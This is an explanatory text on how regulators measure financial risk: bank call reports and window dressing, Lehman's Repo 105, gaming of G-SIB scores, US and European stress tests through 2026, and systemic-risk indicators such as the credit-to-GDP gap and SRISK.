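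Resistance has not fallen consistently as antibiotic use has declined. After farmers stopped using the macrolide tylosin to promote growth, macrolide resistance in *Campylobacter coli*, a common cause of food poisoning, fell from 66% to 20% in pigs between 1998 and 2005. It then stayed between 10% and 20% until 2010, while vets continued to prescribe macrolides for disease. Duarte and colleagues report that in the 2024 data, resistance in a related species, *Campylobacter jejuni*, was stable in broilers and cattle. A larger share of the *Salmonella* Typhimurium from Danish pork was susceptible to every drug tested than in 2023, but one variant was still often resistant to ampicillin, sulfamethoxazole and tetracycline together.

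Danish farms are only one source of the resistant bacteria that reach Danish patients. In 2024, 54% of *Campylobacter jejuni* infections caught while travelling were resistant to both ciprofloxacin and tetracycline, compared with 20% of infections caught in Denmark and 16% of *C. jejuni* from Danish broilers. Since 2023, DANMAP has investigated whether one kind of resistant *E. coli* found in animals and meat, including imported chicken, causes bloodstream infections in Danes. It has found no clear evidence of this so far, according to DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025).

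## Bank call reports and the problem of the reporting date

Bank regulators rarely have third-party records like those pharmacies and vets supply to VetStat, so they rely mostly on what banks report about themselves. In the United States, the basic filing is the call report, a standard form that every bank with federally insured deposits must submit each quarter. It lists what the bank owns and owes, and what it earned and lost. The government publishes most of each report, for more than 4,000 banks.

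The bank's chief financial officer signs a declaration that the report is correct, and two or three directors attest it. Regulators can fine a bank for each day that a report is late or a false report goes uncorrected. Before adjustment for inflation, the maximum fine is $2,000 a day for an inadvertent mistake and, for a knowingly false report, $1 million a day or 1% of the bank's assets a day, whichever is less. Examiners also visit banks and can compare the reports with the books.

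Much of a call report consists of balances, such as loans, deposits and capital, at the close of business on the last day of the quarter. A bank that expects to look weak on that day can sell assets or pay off debts just before it and reverse the deals just after. Bankers call this window dressing, and a bank can do it without reporting any false figures.

### Surprise dates

Under the national banking law of 1864, federally chartered banks reported their position on the first Monday of January, April, July and October, so every banker knew the dates years ahead. Congress replaced those reports in 1869 with *An Act regulating the Reports of National Banking Associations*. Under the new act, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises these banks, called for at least five reports a year, each showing the bank's position on "any past day" he chose. The bank had five days to reply. Its president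 or cashier swore to the figures, three directors signed them, and the bank paid to print them in a local newspaper. A late bank was fined $100 a day, which the Treasury could deduct from the interest on bonds the bank had deposited to back its banknotes.

Congress gave no reason in the Act, but it probably wanted to prevent window dressing. The request arrived after the reporting date had passed, so a bank could no longer tidy its balance sheet for that date and had to either report what had been there or lie under oath.

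The Comptroller could surprise banks only by choosing unexpected dates. According to TIME's *First Call*, an article from the 1930s, calls went out regularly at the end of each quarter until the banking crisis of 1931, so bankers could often guess the date even though the law let the Comptroller pick another. Today federal regulators set four reporting dates a year for all insured banks, using the last day of each quarter. Under *Reports to Comptroller of the Currency* in the US Code, the Comptroller can still call for additional reports from national banks on dates he chooses.

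Fixed dates make the figures easier to use. Farmers borrow in spring and repay after the harvest, so a country bank's loans rise and fall with the seasons. Comparing 31 March figures from one year to the next removes most of this effect, as year-to-year comparison did for Keeling's carbon dioxide readings. If the Comptroller picked 5 March one year and 14 April the next, part of any change would reflect the planting season. Banks also close their books at the end of the quarter, so reporting on that date means the balance sheet and income figures cover matching periods, and staff have less reason to make hasty estimates.

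Quarter-end reporting means a bank has to look safe on only four of about 250 business days a year. Regulators have reduced this problem by also asking banks for some averages, including average total assets over the quarter, calculated from daily or weekly figures. The main US leverage ratio for banks uses that average. If a bank's quarter-end assets are regularly far below the average, an examiner has good reason to ask why.

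### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

The parent company of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, published quarterly accounts for investors instead of filing call reports, but those accounts had the same weakness. Lehman used a device called Repo 105 to keep about $49 billion off its balance sheet at the end of February 2008 and about $50 billion at the end of May. It went bankrupt that September. Anton Valukas, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, made the practice public in 2010.

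A repo, short for repurchase agreement, is a loan structured as a sale. A bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back at a slightly higher price, often within days. Because the bank will get the securities back, accountants normally leave them on its balance sheet and record the obligation to repay the cash as a debt.

In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, more than lenders usually demanded. Lehman argued that the cash would not cover the cost of replacing the securities if the lender failed to return them, and that under the US accounting rules of the time it had therefore given up control of them. It recorded the transaction as a sale and used the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended. A few days later it borrowed again to buy the securities back.

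Suppose a bank has $1,000 of assets, $960 of debts and $40 of equity, the owners' stake that absorbs losses. It raises $100 through a repo and uses the cash to repay other debts:

| | Before | After an ordinary repo | After a Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $1,000 | $1,000 | $900 |
| Debts | $960 | $960 | $860 |
| Equity | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Assets ÷ equity | 25 | 25 | 22.5 |

An ordinary repo replaces one debt with another, so total debt stays the same. With a Repo 105, $105 of securities leave the balance sheet and the bank records $5 as the value of its right to buy them back, so its assets fall by $100. The bank must still pay about $100 within days to buy the securities back, but that commitment no longer appears among its debts. Its reported leverage falls by a tenth even though its risk has hardly changed.

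Lehman preferred a net leverage ratio, which left out some low-risk assets. It reported a ratio of 12.1 for the end of May 2008, but according to Valukas, it would have been 13.9 without Repo 105. Investors were watching this ratio closely after the near-collapse of Bear Stearns, another investment bank, in March.

Quarterly averages would have exposed most of this, because a bank that keeps $50 billion off its books for one week in a 13-week quarter lowers its average assets by less than $4 billion. But averaging would not have corrected the accounting itself, so a bank that rolled over its Repo 105 deals all quarter could still have kept the full $50 billion out of the average. The US accounting standard-setter dealt with that problem in 2011 by removing the test that Lehman's argument relied on.

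### Year-end scores of the largest banks

After the crisis, regulators gave banks another reason for window dressing. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, scores the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure could do. Banks with high scores must hold extra capital, and the scores are based mainly on year-end figures.

The score adds up a bank's share of several kinds of activity, such as lending to other financial firms and holding assets for customers. In the US version of the method, each contributes:

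points = bank's amount ÷ world total × weight × 10,000

Privately negotiated derivatives have a weight of 6.67% in a bank's score. They are measured by notional value, the face amount used to calculate payments, which is far larger than the sum at risk. A bank with €30 trillion of these contracts, out of a world total of €600 trillion, would get 33 points from them. If it cut them by a tenth for the last day of the year and other banks changed nothing, it would lose about 3 points.

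That usually makes no difference, because the extra capital requirement rises in steps. But at 330 points a bank must hold extra capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more), compared with 1.5% just below 330. If the temporary cut lowers the bank's score from 332 to 329 and it has €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €5 billion less capital.

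Banks do shrink at the end of the year, but holidays and other year-end rules, such as bank taxes, could also explain this. To separate these causes, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022 and compared those whose scores were close to a threshold with those further away. The two groups behaved broadly alike at year-end before the extra capital rules took effect in 2016. Afterwards, banks near a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more. Holidays and taxes should have affected both groups, so they are a poor explanation for the difference.

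The team estimated that the scores cause banks to cut about €30 trillion of derivatives at year-end, which is 5% of the world total and around half of the year-end drop. The team's later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), gave a range of 3% to 5%. The team also found weaker evidence that the scores lead banks to cut repos.

The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest US banks, disputes such findings in *GSIB scores and window dressing*. It examined US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear evidence of systematic window dressing by its members. But the data begin two years after the capital rules took effect, so they can't show whether behaviour changed when the rules arrived. The objection is more convincing as a warning against applying a worldwide average to each American bank.

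Because the scores depend on each bank's share of the world total, cuts by some banks can raise the scores of others. If every bank cut its derivatives by a tenth, their shares would stay the same and no bank would gain. In practice, Naylor and colleagues note, banks that mainly trade in markets can shrink more easily than those that lend to households. They cite a study estimating that year-end cuts lowered the capital requirements of up to 13 EU banks between 2014 and 2020, and kept three of them off the list of globally important banks.

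### Averages over the year

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values, according to the research firm Finadium. The Committee asked for views on averaging daily, month-end or quarter-end figures and preferred daily ones (Retail Banker International, *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*). With daily averages, a bank that cut its derivatives by 10% for two weeks would lower its yearly figure by only about 0.4%.

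There is some evidence that averaging changes behaviour. EU banks could calculate one leverage ratio from quarter-end positions, while banks in some other places had to average daily ones. A study that Naylor and colleagues cite found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the others.

The Committee had still not finished the reform by June 2026. The US Federal Reserve proposed its own version that March in *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026). Nine of the 12 indicators in the main US score currently use values for 31 December alone. The proposal would require daily averages for most items that banks can trade quickly, including derivatives, and monthly averages for others, such as assets too illiquid to have a market price. Payments and the underwriting of new securities would need no change. Banks already report them as totals for the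 whole year, so there is no single day to prepare for.

The proposal would also narrow the bands in a second US score that often determines how much extra capital a bank needs. With smaller steps, a bank would gain less by dipping just under a threshold.

ISDA (2026), the derivatives industry's trade association, asked the Federal Reserve to calculate average derivatives holdings from monthly figures instead of daily ones. Banks periodically cancel contracts that offset each other, a process called compression, and ISDA argued that daily figures would include contracts that build up only until the next round. This is a reasonable objection to notional value as a measure of risk. But if regulators used month-end figures, banks would know the 12 reporting dates each year and could time compression to lower the figures on those dates.

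Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the rule to be final shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Until regulators put averaging into effect, banks still have a reason to shrink on 31 December.

### Data powers added after 2008

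Better timing can't help if the form omits what regulators need to know. Suppose two banks each report $10 billion of mortgages, but the first lent 60% of the value of each house and the second lent 95%. If house prices fall by 20%, the first bank could still recover its money by selling the houses of borrowers who default. The second would lose at least $15 of every $95 it had lent to such borrowers. Before prices fell, both balance sheets would have shown the same mortgage total.

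Since the crisis, the Federal Reserve has therefore collected much more detailed returns from large banking groups, called the FR Y-14 series. Some are filed monthly, and the series includes records of individual mortgages, credit card accounts and business loans. The Federal Reserve keeps each firm's records confidential and uses them mainly in its stress tests. The returns have to change with the risks they track. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve proposed dropping items it no longer needed and collecting others.

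Banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets must file a separate quarterly return, the FR Y-15, which covers links between financial firms and supplies the figures for the capital scores. The Federal Reserve requires it largely under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that rewrote US financial regulation after the crisis.

Many of the firms that lend and borrow in financial markets are not banks, so in the same law Congress created the Office of Financial Research, a part of the Treasury that collects and analyses data on the whole financial system. The office can require financial companies to supply data and can issue a subpoena if they refuse. Before demanding regular reports, it must consult the existing regulators and use data they already hold where possible. This spares firms from reporting the same thing twice but slows the office down. It did not adopt a rule making large firms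 report their privately arranged repos every day until 2024, 16 years after Lehman failed. Until then, regulators had no regular, comprehensive figures for that part of the repo market.

Analysts also need to know when two reports refer to the same firm. Lehman's group had many legally separate companies, and its trading partners often recorded the same one under different names. If one bank records a borrower as "LBIE" and another records it as "Lehman Brothers International (Europe)", a computer may count it as two. After the crisis, the G20 governments backed a common 20-character code, the legal entity identifier, for any company or fund that takes part in financial transactions. More than two million now have one. Adoption is highest where regulators require it, as they do for derivatives in the United States and the EU, and much lower among companies that only borrow from a bank.

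## Bank stress tests from 2009 to 2026

A bank's regulatory returns show what it held on a past date, not how it would fare in a recession. A stress test calculates how much capital (the owners' equity, as in the Lehman example) a bank would have left after a specified severe scenario. The test can give early warning because the losses are still hypothetical, but it covers only the dangers in the scenario.

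### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve tests US banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, the larger ones every year and most of the others every second year. Each test begins with a hypothetical severe recession, described by 28 variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. Banks with large trading businesses are also tested against a sudden shock to market prices and the default of a major trading partner.

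The Federal Reserve then runs 21 models, which combine the scenario with each bank's data to project its losses and income over nine quarters. For a group of loans, the basic calculation is:

projected loss = amount lent × share that defaults × share of defaulted loans the bank never recovers

Suppose a bank has 500 of loans, 20% default and the bank recovers half of that money. It loses 50 on loans. It loses another 20 on securities, which makes 70 in total, and earns 30 over the same period after expenses. Ignoring tax, the result is:

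| | Before | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 120 | 120 − 70 + 30 = 80 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Capital ratio | 12% | 8% |

Risk-weighted assets stay at 1,000 because the Federal Reserve assumes the bank neither grows nor shrinks. If the bank could cut them to 700 by refusing to make new loans, the same 80 of capital would give a ratio of 11.4%, and the bank would look safer because it had denied its customers credit during a recession.

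The legal minimum for this ratio is 4.5%, so the bank stays well above it. But since 2020 the size of the fall has also set an extra requirement, the stress capital buffer. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a Federal Reserve staff memo, give the formula:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year's planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets

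The buffer can't be less than 2.5%. If the bank plans to pay dividends of 5, its buffer is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 9%, or 90 of capital. A bank that started with exactly 9% could go through the scenario, pay its dividends and still have 4.5%. This bank has 30 more than it needs. If its ratio fell below 9%, it would face automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

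Each additional percentage point in the projected fall raises the capital this bank must hold by 10, so the bank has good reason to study how the models work.

### The US test of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not trust American banks' financial reports, and Citigroup's shares briefly traded below one dollar. Supervisors announced a test of the 19 largest banking groups, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. The test used balance sheets from the end of 2008, so no bank could prepare by rearranging its books.

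The Federal Reserve published the results on 7 May 2009. It projected losses of about $600 billion over two years and a loan loss rate of 9.1%, higher than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the 19 groups needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital. The report listed those ten and the amount each needed, from $0.6 billion for PNC to $33.9 billion for Bank of America. It also gave each group's projected losses by type of loan.

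The Treasury had promised to supply the capital if a bank couldn't raise it privately within six months. Nine of the ten met their targets by November without using the Treasury's new fund. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, got public money from a separate programme for the car industry.

In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) studied how bank shares moved around the announcements. They found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares did worse at banks whose capital gaps were larger than expected.

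Confidence also recovered because the government had already put capital into all the large banks and the Federal Reserve was buying bonds on a huge scale. The test succeeded without an especially harsh scenario. Critics called its assumptions mild, and unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the scenario's 8.9%.

### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

European supervisors published results for 91 banks in July 2010 and, through the new European Banking Authority, for 90 banks in July 2011. They also named the banks that failed the tests.

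| | US, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks found short of capital | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| What happened next | Nine of ten banks met their targets by November | Ireland sought a rescue in November | Three governments rescued Dexia in October |

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed the 2010 stress test. Four months later, Ireland agreed a rescue of €85 billion with the EU and the International Monetary Fund, including up to €35 billion for its banks. In the 2011 test, Dexia, a Belgian-French lender, had a core capital ratio of 10.4% after the adverse scenario, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. Within three months, Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing.

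In 2010 investors worried that a government such as Greece's would not repay its debts, but that year's test left out most of this danger. Supervisors applied losses only to government bonds that banks held for trading, and banks planned to keep most of theirs. If a bank had €10 billion of Greek bonds, with €1 billion of them for trading, a 20% drop in price would cost it €2 billion, but the test would count only €0.2 billion. In 2011 supervisors also made banks set aside something against the bonds they planned to keep, but still did not include a Greek default.

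Dexia was also vulnerable to a run, which no capital ratio would have revealed. The test measured only whether a bank could absorb losses. Dexia financed long-term lending with short-term borrowing, and it had to hand over large amounts of cash as security on contracts that protected it against rising interest rates. When lenders stopped renewing their loans, Dexia ran out of cash.

The European tests also lacked the American guarantee. Each government backed its own banks, and some governments were close to losing access to credit. In Ireland, the cost of rescuing the banks was a large part of the state's financial trouble. If a supervisor announces a large capital gap that nobody is ready to fill, creditors have a reason to run. European supervisors therefore had a motive to find small gaps, and investors knew it.

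In December 2011 the European Banking Authority asked banks to raise €115 billion, 46 times the shortfall it had reported in July. It had raised the pass mark to 9% and valued government bonds at market prices. The banks had not deteriorated that much in five months, so most of the increase came from the stricter standards.

Ireland's own test of March 2011 suggests that harsh results can reassure people. Its central bank hired an outside firm, BlackRock, to estimate loan losses, published the estimates in detail and told four banks to raise €24 billion. This time, rescue money from the EU and the International Monetary Fund was already available. Deposits at Irish banks stabilised later that year, though the rescue as a whole must have helped.

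### The 2026 results

The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks in 2026 and projected just over $708 billion of losses. Credit cards accounted for about $200 billion, business loans for $160 billion and commercial property loans for $75 billion. Its scenario was about as severe as the previous year's overall, but with a different mix:

| Change in the scenario | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
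| Economic output | −7.8% | −4.6% |
| House prices | −33% | −30% |
| Commercial property prices | −30% | −39% |
| Share prices | −50% | −58% |
| Interest rate on 10-year government bonds | falls to 1.0% | falls to 2.3% |

The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8% to 11.2%, and every bank stayed above the minimum. This was the smallest fall since the Federal Reserve reformed the tests in 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026).

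A smaller fall does not necessarily mean that banks had become safer. Their loans grew by about 10% in 2025, which raised projected losses. Higher projected interest income more than offset this increase (Federal Reserve, 2026). Income was higher partly because interest rates fell less in the scenario than in the previous year's, and partly because the models project higher income in a recession for a bank that has recently earned more. A good year for lending therefore improves a bank's result just as it is taking on more loans. The two years' tests also covered different groups of banks, since only 22 took part in 2025.

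Aiken and colleagues recalculated the 2025 result with models that the Federal Reserve proposed to adopt. The new income models would have made the fall 0.8 points larger, but other changes, mainly to projected loan losses and operational losses such as fraud, would have made it 0.9 points smaller. Together, the changes would have reduced the fall from 1.7 to 1.6 points. (These figures are for a slightly different group of banks.) Since a reasonable change to a single model can shift the result by half a point or more, a difference of a few tenths between years is little evidence that banks have become safer or riskier.

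The 2026 results had no effect on capital requirements. In February the Federal Reserve had voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that had been through public comment. Michael Barr, a board member who had previously led its bank supervision, voted against. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels and ignored the banks' most recent risks. Some banks that did well in 2026 might otherwise have had their buffers cut, but a bank that had moved into riskier lending in 2025 didn't have to hold more capital for it.

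### The dispute over publishing the test

The Federal Reserve had long published its scenarios each February and a general description of its models, but not the full equations, and banks wanted more disclosure. Just before Christmas 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on both the scenarios and the models. It gave its reason in the announcement's title, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (Federal Reserve, 2024). That June, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Banking trade groups sued over the tests the day after the Fed's announcement.

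The case for publishing the models rests on due process. A buffer can require a large bank to hold billions of dollars of extra capital, and US agencies normally have to publish a binding rule in draft and answer comments on it. The models that set the buffers had never gone through this process. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman argued in a statement carried by regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025) that firms are entitled to clear rules and that capital requirements should be open to public scrutiny. Aiken and colleagues add that publication would let academics and analysts find mistakes, banks plan how much capital a new line of business would need, and investors make better use of the results.

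Outside criticism has already changed the models. Morgan Stanley asked the Federal Reserve to reconsider its buffer in 2025, and the Federal Reserve agreed to recalculate it. In 2026 it made two matching changes for every bank. One concerned the default of a bank's largest trading partner. Previously, that partner could be a government with an excellent credit rating unless it was one of seven named countries. The model now excludes all governments rated AA− or better. This supports the case for scrutiny, but the scrutiny is biased because a bank will appeal against a model that exaggerates its losses and has no reason to report one that understates them.

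Barr argues against full publication. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes him calling it "the equivalent of handing out the questions to the test in advance". The danger is that banks will fit their portfolios to the test. Suppose the published model assigns a loss of 6% to two kinds of loan, but the second would really lose 10% in a recession and so pays more interest. If a bank moves 100 from the first kind to the second, it earns more and its projected loss stays at 6, but its real loss in a recession rises to 10. Like the Danish vets who switched to brands that counted as fewer doses, the bank has reported nothing false.

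Banks can learn a good deal about the stress test without seeing its equations. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found that projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both years. A bank could therefore guess much of its next result from its last one. Publishing the equations would still show banks on which loans the models underestimate losses, something they can infer only roughly from past totals.

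Aiken and colleagues acknowledge two further drawbacks. Banks might copy the Federal Reserve's models and so share the same blind spots, which the memo calls a "model monoculture". Comment periods could also delay changes while risks build up in areas that the test treats mildly. Under the proposal, the Federal Reserve would have to ask for comment on any change that could move one bank's projected ratio by 0.2 points or the average bank's by 0.1, which would include almost any correction worth making.

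The proposal did protect against last-minute adjustments. It moved the balance sheet date from 31 December to 30 September and scheduled the draft scenarios for about 15 October, so that banks would see them only after the date had passed. For the shock to market prices, the Federal Reserve could choose any day in the preceding year, which for the 2026 test would have meant October 2024 to September 2025. The Comptroller's power in 1869 to ask about "any past day" worked the same way. Such rules stop a bank from adjusting its balance sheet to suit a particular scenario, but not from shifting its lending over several years towards loans for which the published models project low losses.

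The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reported that the final rules largely follow the proposals. Barr, who voted against them, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave the financial system relying on results that lack credibility. The trade groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

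From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's two latest results, which it expects to halve the yearly swings in requirements. The arithmetic supports that estimate, because each new result changes the average by only half the difference between it and the result it replaces, from two years earlier. The drawback is that requirements will respond more slowly. If a bank's projected fall doubles from 2 points to 4, its buffer will at first reflect a fall of only 3.

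### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States has tried a fully published stress test before. In 1992 Congress ordered the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to use a stress test to set capital requirements for the two companies, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. The regulator published its model for comment, including the equations, and finished the rule in 2001. The rule required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage defaults, with interest rates either rising or falling sharply, plus 30% for problems such as fraud or management failure.

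Both companies still met this requirement in the summer of 2008. The government took them over that September, and by 2012 the Treasury had put about $187 billion into them.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined why the test had given no warning. They applied the regulator's equations to later mortgages and found that, for loans from the mid-2000s, the equations predicted far fewer defaults than occurred. The study identifies two main reasons. The regulator had estimated the equations on data that ended in the 1990s and never updated them, although new data arrived every year. It had also based the test's path of house prices on a regional slump around Texas in the 1980s, which was too mild.

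This is good evidence for Barr's claim that public comment makes a test stagnate. The rule had taken nine years to write, and any change would have meant another round of comments from two powerful companies with a lot to lose. But the procedure allowed updates, and a determined regulator could have revised the equations. The Federal Reserve has now committed to reviewing and publishing its models every year.

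The evidence on gaming is weaker. The model for family homes did not use borrowers' credit scores, so the companies could buy loans to riskier borrowers without a matching rise in their required capital. They did buy riskier loans, but they were also losing business to private competitors that had lowered their standards, which would have tempted them to do the same even if the test had been secret.

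The regulator's successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, suspended the requirement in October 2008, a month after the takeover. It replaced the rule in 2020 with one based mainly on risk weights and fixed buffers, like those for banks.

### Silicon Valley Bank and rising interest rates

The Federal Reserve's tests missed an important risk even though the models were kept secret. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, roughly tripled its deposits between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the money into long-term bonds at low interest rates. The bonds were safe in that the borrowers would repay, but existing bonds with low rates lose value when market rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its value if the market rate rises from 1.5% to 4%.

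The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5% by the following February. At the end of 2022 the bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to keep, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital, so it reported a capital ratio of about 12%, the same as the bank in the example above. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on the sale of other bonds. Most of its deposits were too large to be fully insured. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

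The Federal Reserve had never stress-tested the bank. The bank's assets passed $100 billion in 2021, but under the rules for banks of its size, its first test would have come in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure (2023). An earlier test would probably not have helped, because the scenarios followed the pattern of past recessions, in which interest rates usually fall. If the market rate drops from 1.5% to 0.5%, the same ten-year bond gains nearly 10% in value, so the position that ruined the bank would have improved its test result.

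In 2024 the Federal Reserve ran a separate exercise in which interest rates rose and banks had to pay much more for deposits. It published results only for the banks as a group and did not use them to set any bank's capital requirement. Choosing what to leave out of a scenario is a problem for any new risk, including AI. British MPs have asked financial regulators to run AI-specific stress tests.

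The 2025 proposal on publishing the tests also made interest rates in the main scenario more predictable. Its guide has the rate on ten-year government bonds falling by 1 to 3 percentage points. The separate shock to market prices can include rising rates, as it did in 2026, and the final rules will test banks against two such shocks each year and count the worse result. But these shocks apply only to banks with large trading businesses, and Silicon Valley Bank did not have one.

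## Systemic risk indicators and the warnings before 2008

A stress test calculates each bank's losses separately and assumes that its balance sheet stays the same size. In a real crisis, banks act to protect themselves, and this can hurt other banks. Suppose a bank has 100 of assets and 5 of equity, so its assets are 20 times its equity. If it loses 1, it has 99 of assets and 4 of equity. To get back to 20 times, it must sell 19 of assets and repay debt. If it is the only seller, the price hardly moves. But if many banks hold the same assets and sell together, and the price falls by 5%, each loses 4 on the 80 it has kept, which is all its remaining equity. A supervisor looking at any one of these banks alone would probably have approved of the sale.

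Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system as a whole stops serving the economy. In *SRISK*, Brownlees and Engle (2017) point out that a stronger competitor cannot absorb a failed firm in a downturn, and that a financial system short of capital stops supplying ordinary credit. Two indicators of systemic risk are the credit-to-GDP gap, which tracks how far borrowing has outgrown the economy, and SRISK, which estimates how much capital each firm would lack in a crash.

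### The credit-to-GDP gap

The credit-to-GDP gap starts from household and non-financial company debt as a percentage of annual economic output. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) counts debt from every source, including bond investors and foreign lenders, so a bank cannot lower the figure by moving loans off its books. It leaves out government debt and loans between financial firms.

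A rising ratio may only mean that more people can get a mortgage as a country's financial system develops. The gap therefore measures the excess over a long-run trend:

gap = (credit ÷ GDP × 100) − trend

The trend comes from a standard statistical tool, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which finds the line that makes this total as small as possible:

sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

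The first part penalises a line that strays from the data, and the second penalises bends. If λ (lambda) were zero, the trend would follow the data exactly and the gap would always be zero. If λ were very large, the trend would be a straight line. For ordinary business cycles, economists use 1,600 with quarterly data. The Basel Committee uses 400,000 because credit cycles last longer. Under a common rule, λ rises with the fourth power of the cycle's length, so 400,000 suits cycles about four times as long (1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600).

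The trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, because a regulator at the time would have had nothing later.

The gap then guides the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must hold during a credit boom. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets from 10 points. In between:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The Committee's figures for Britain give these results:

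| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 Q1 | 102.8 | 110.1 | −7.3 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005 Q4 | 131.9 | 127.0 | 4.9 | 0.9% |
| 2006 Q2 | 139.1 | 129.4 | 9.7 | 2.4% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

Banks get up to a year's notice before the buffer rises, but a regulator can cancel it at once so that banks can absorb losses without cutting their lending. If the scheme had existed in September 2006, a British regulator could have used the second-quarter figures to order a buffer of 2.4%. It would have been in force a year later, when depositors ran on the mortgage lender Northern Rock.

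The gap is a poor guide to when to release the buffer. It kept widening after the crisis began, partly because GDP was shrinking. In the second quarter of 2009 lending fell, but the gap was still 21 points. The Basel Committee therefore tells regulators to watch for signs of market stress and use their judgement.

### SRISK

SRISK is the capital that a financial firm could expect to lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

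SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − fall in the firm's shares)

Here *k* is the share of its assets that the firm should fund with equity, usually 8%, and equity means the market value of its shares. A firm with debt of 900 and equity of 100 has assets of 1,000, so it needs 80 of equity and has 20 to spare. If a crash halves the value of its shares, it has 50 of equity against 950 of assets, so it needs 76 and is 26 short. The formula gives the same shortfall: 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.5 = 26.

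The 50% is the fall in the firm's own shares, which has to be estimated. Brownlees and Engle modelled how volatile each firm's shares were and how closely they moved with the market. They simulated many possible months and averaged the firm's losses over those in which the market fell by more than 10%. NYU Stern, the business school that publishes current SRISK figures, assumes a 40% market fall over six months and uses a shortcut:

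fall in the firm's shares = 1 − 0.6^beta

Beta measures how strongly a share usually moves with the market. If the market falls by 40%, shares with a beta of 1 also fall by 40%, and a beta of about 1.36 gives the 50% fall in the example.

Brownlees and Engle calculate the system's total by adding up firms' shortfalls and ignoring firms with capital to spare, since those firms are unlikely to put it into weaker rivals during a crash. But each firm's figure is an average across simulated crashes, including any in which it has a surplus. If a firm would be 30 short in half of the simulated crashes and have 10 to spare in the other half, its SRISK is 10, although the average rescue would cost 15.

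SRISK needs only share prices and published accounts, so analysts can calculate it without any bank's cooperation. *Capital Shortfall*, by Engle, Acharya and Richardson, describes it as similar in concept to official stress tests. However, misleading accounts distort the result. When Lehman Brothers used Repo 105 to hide about $50 billion of debt, it lowered its SRISK by 8% of that amount, or $4 billion.

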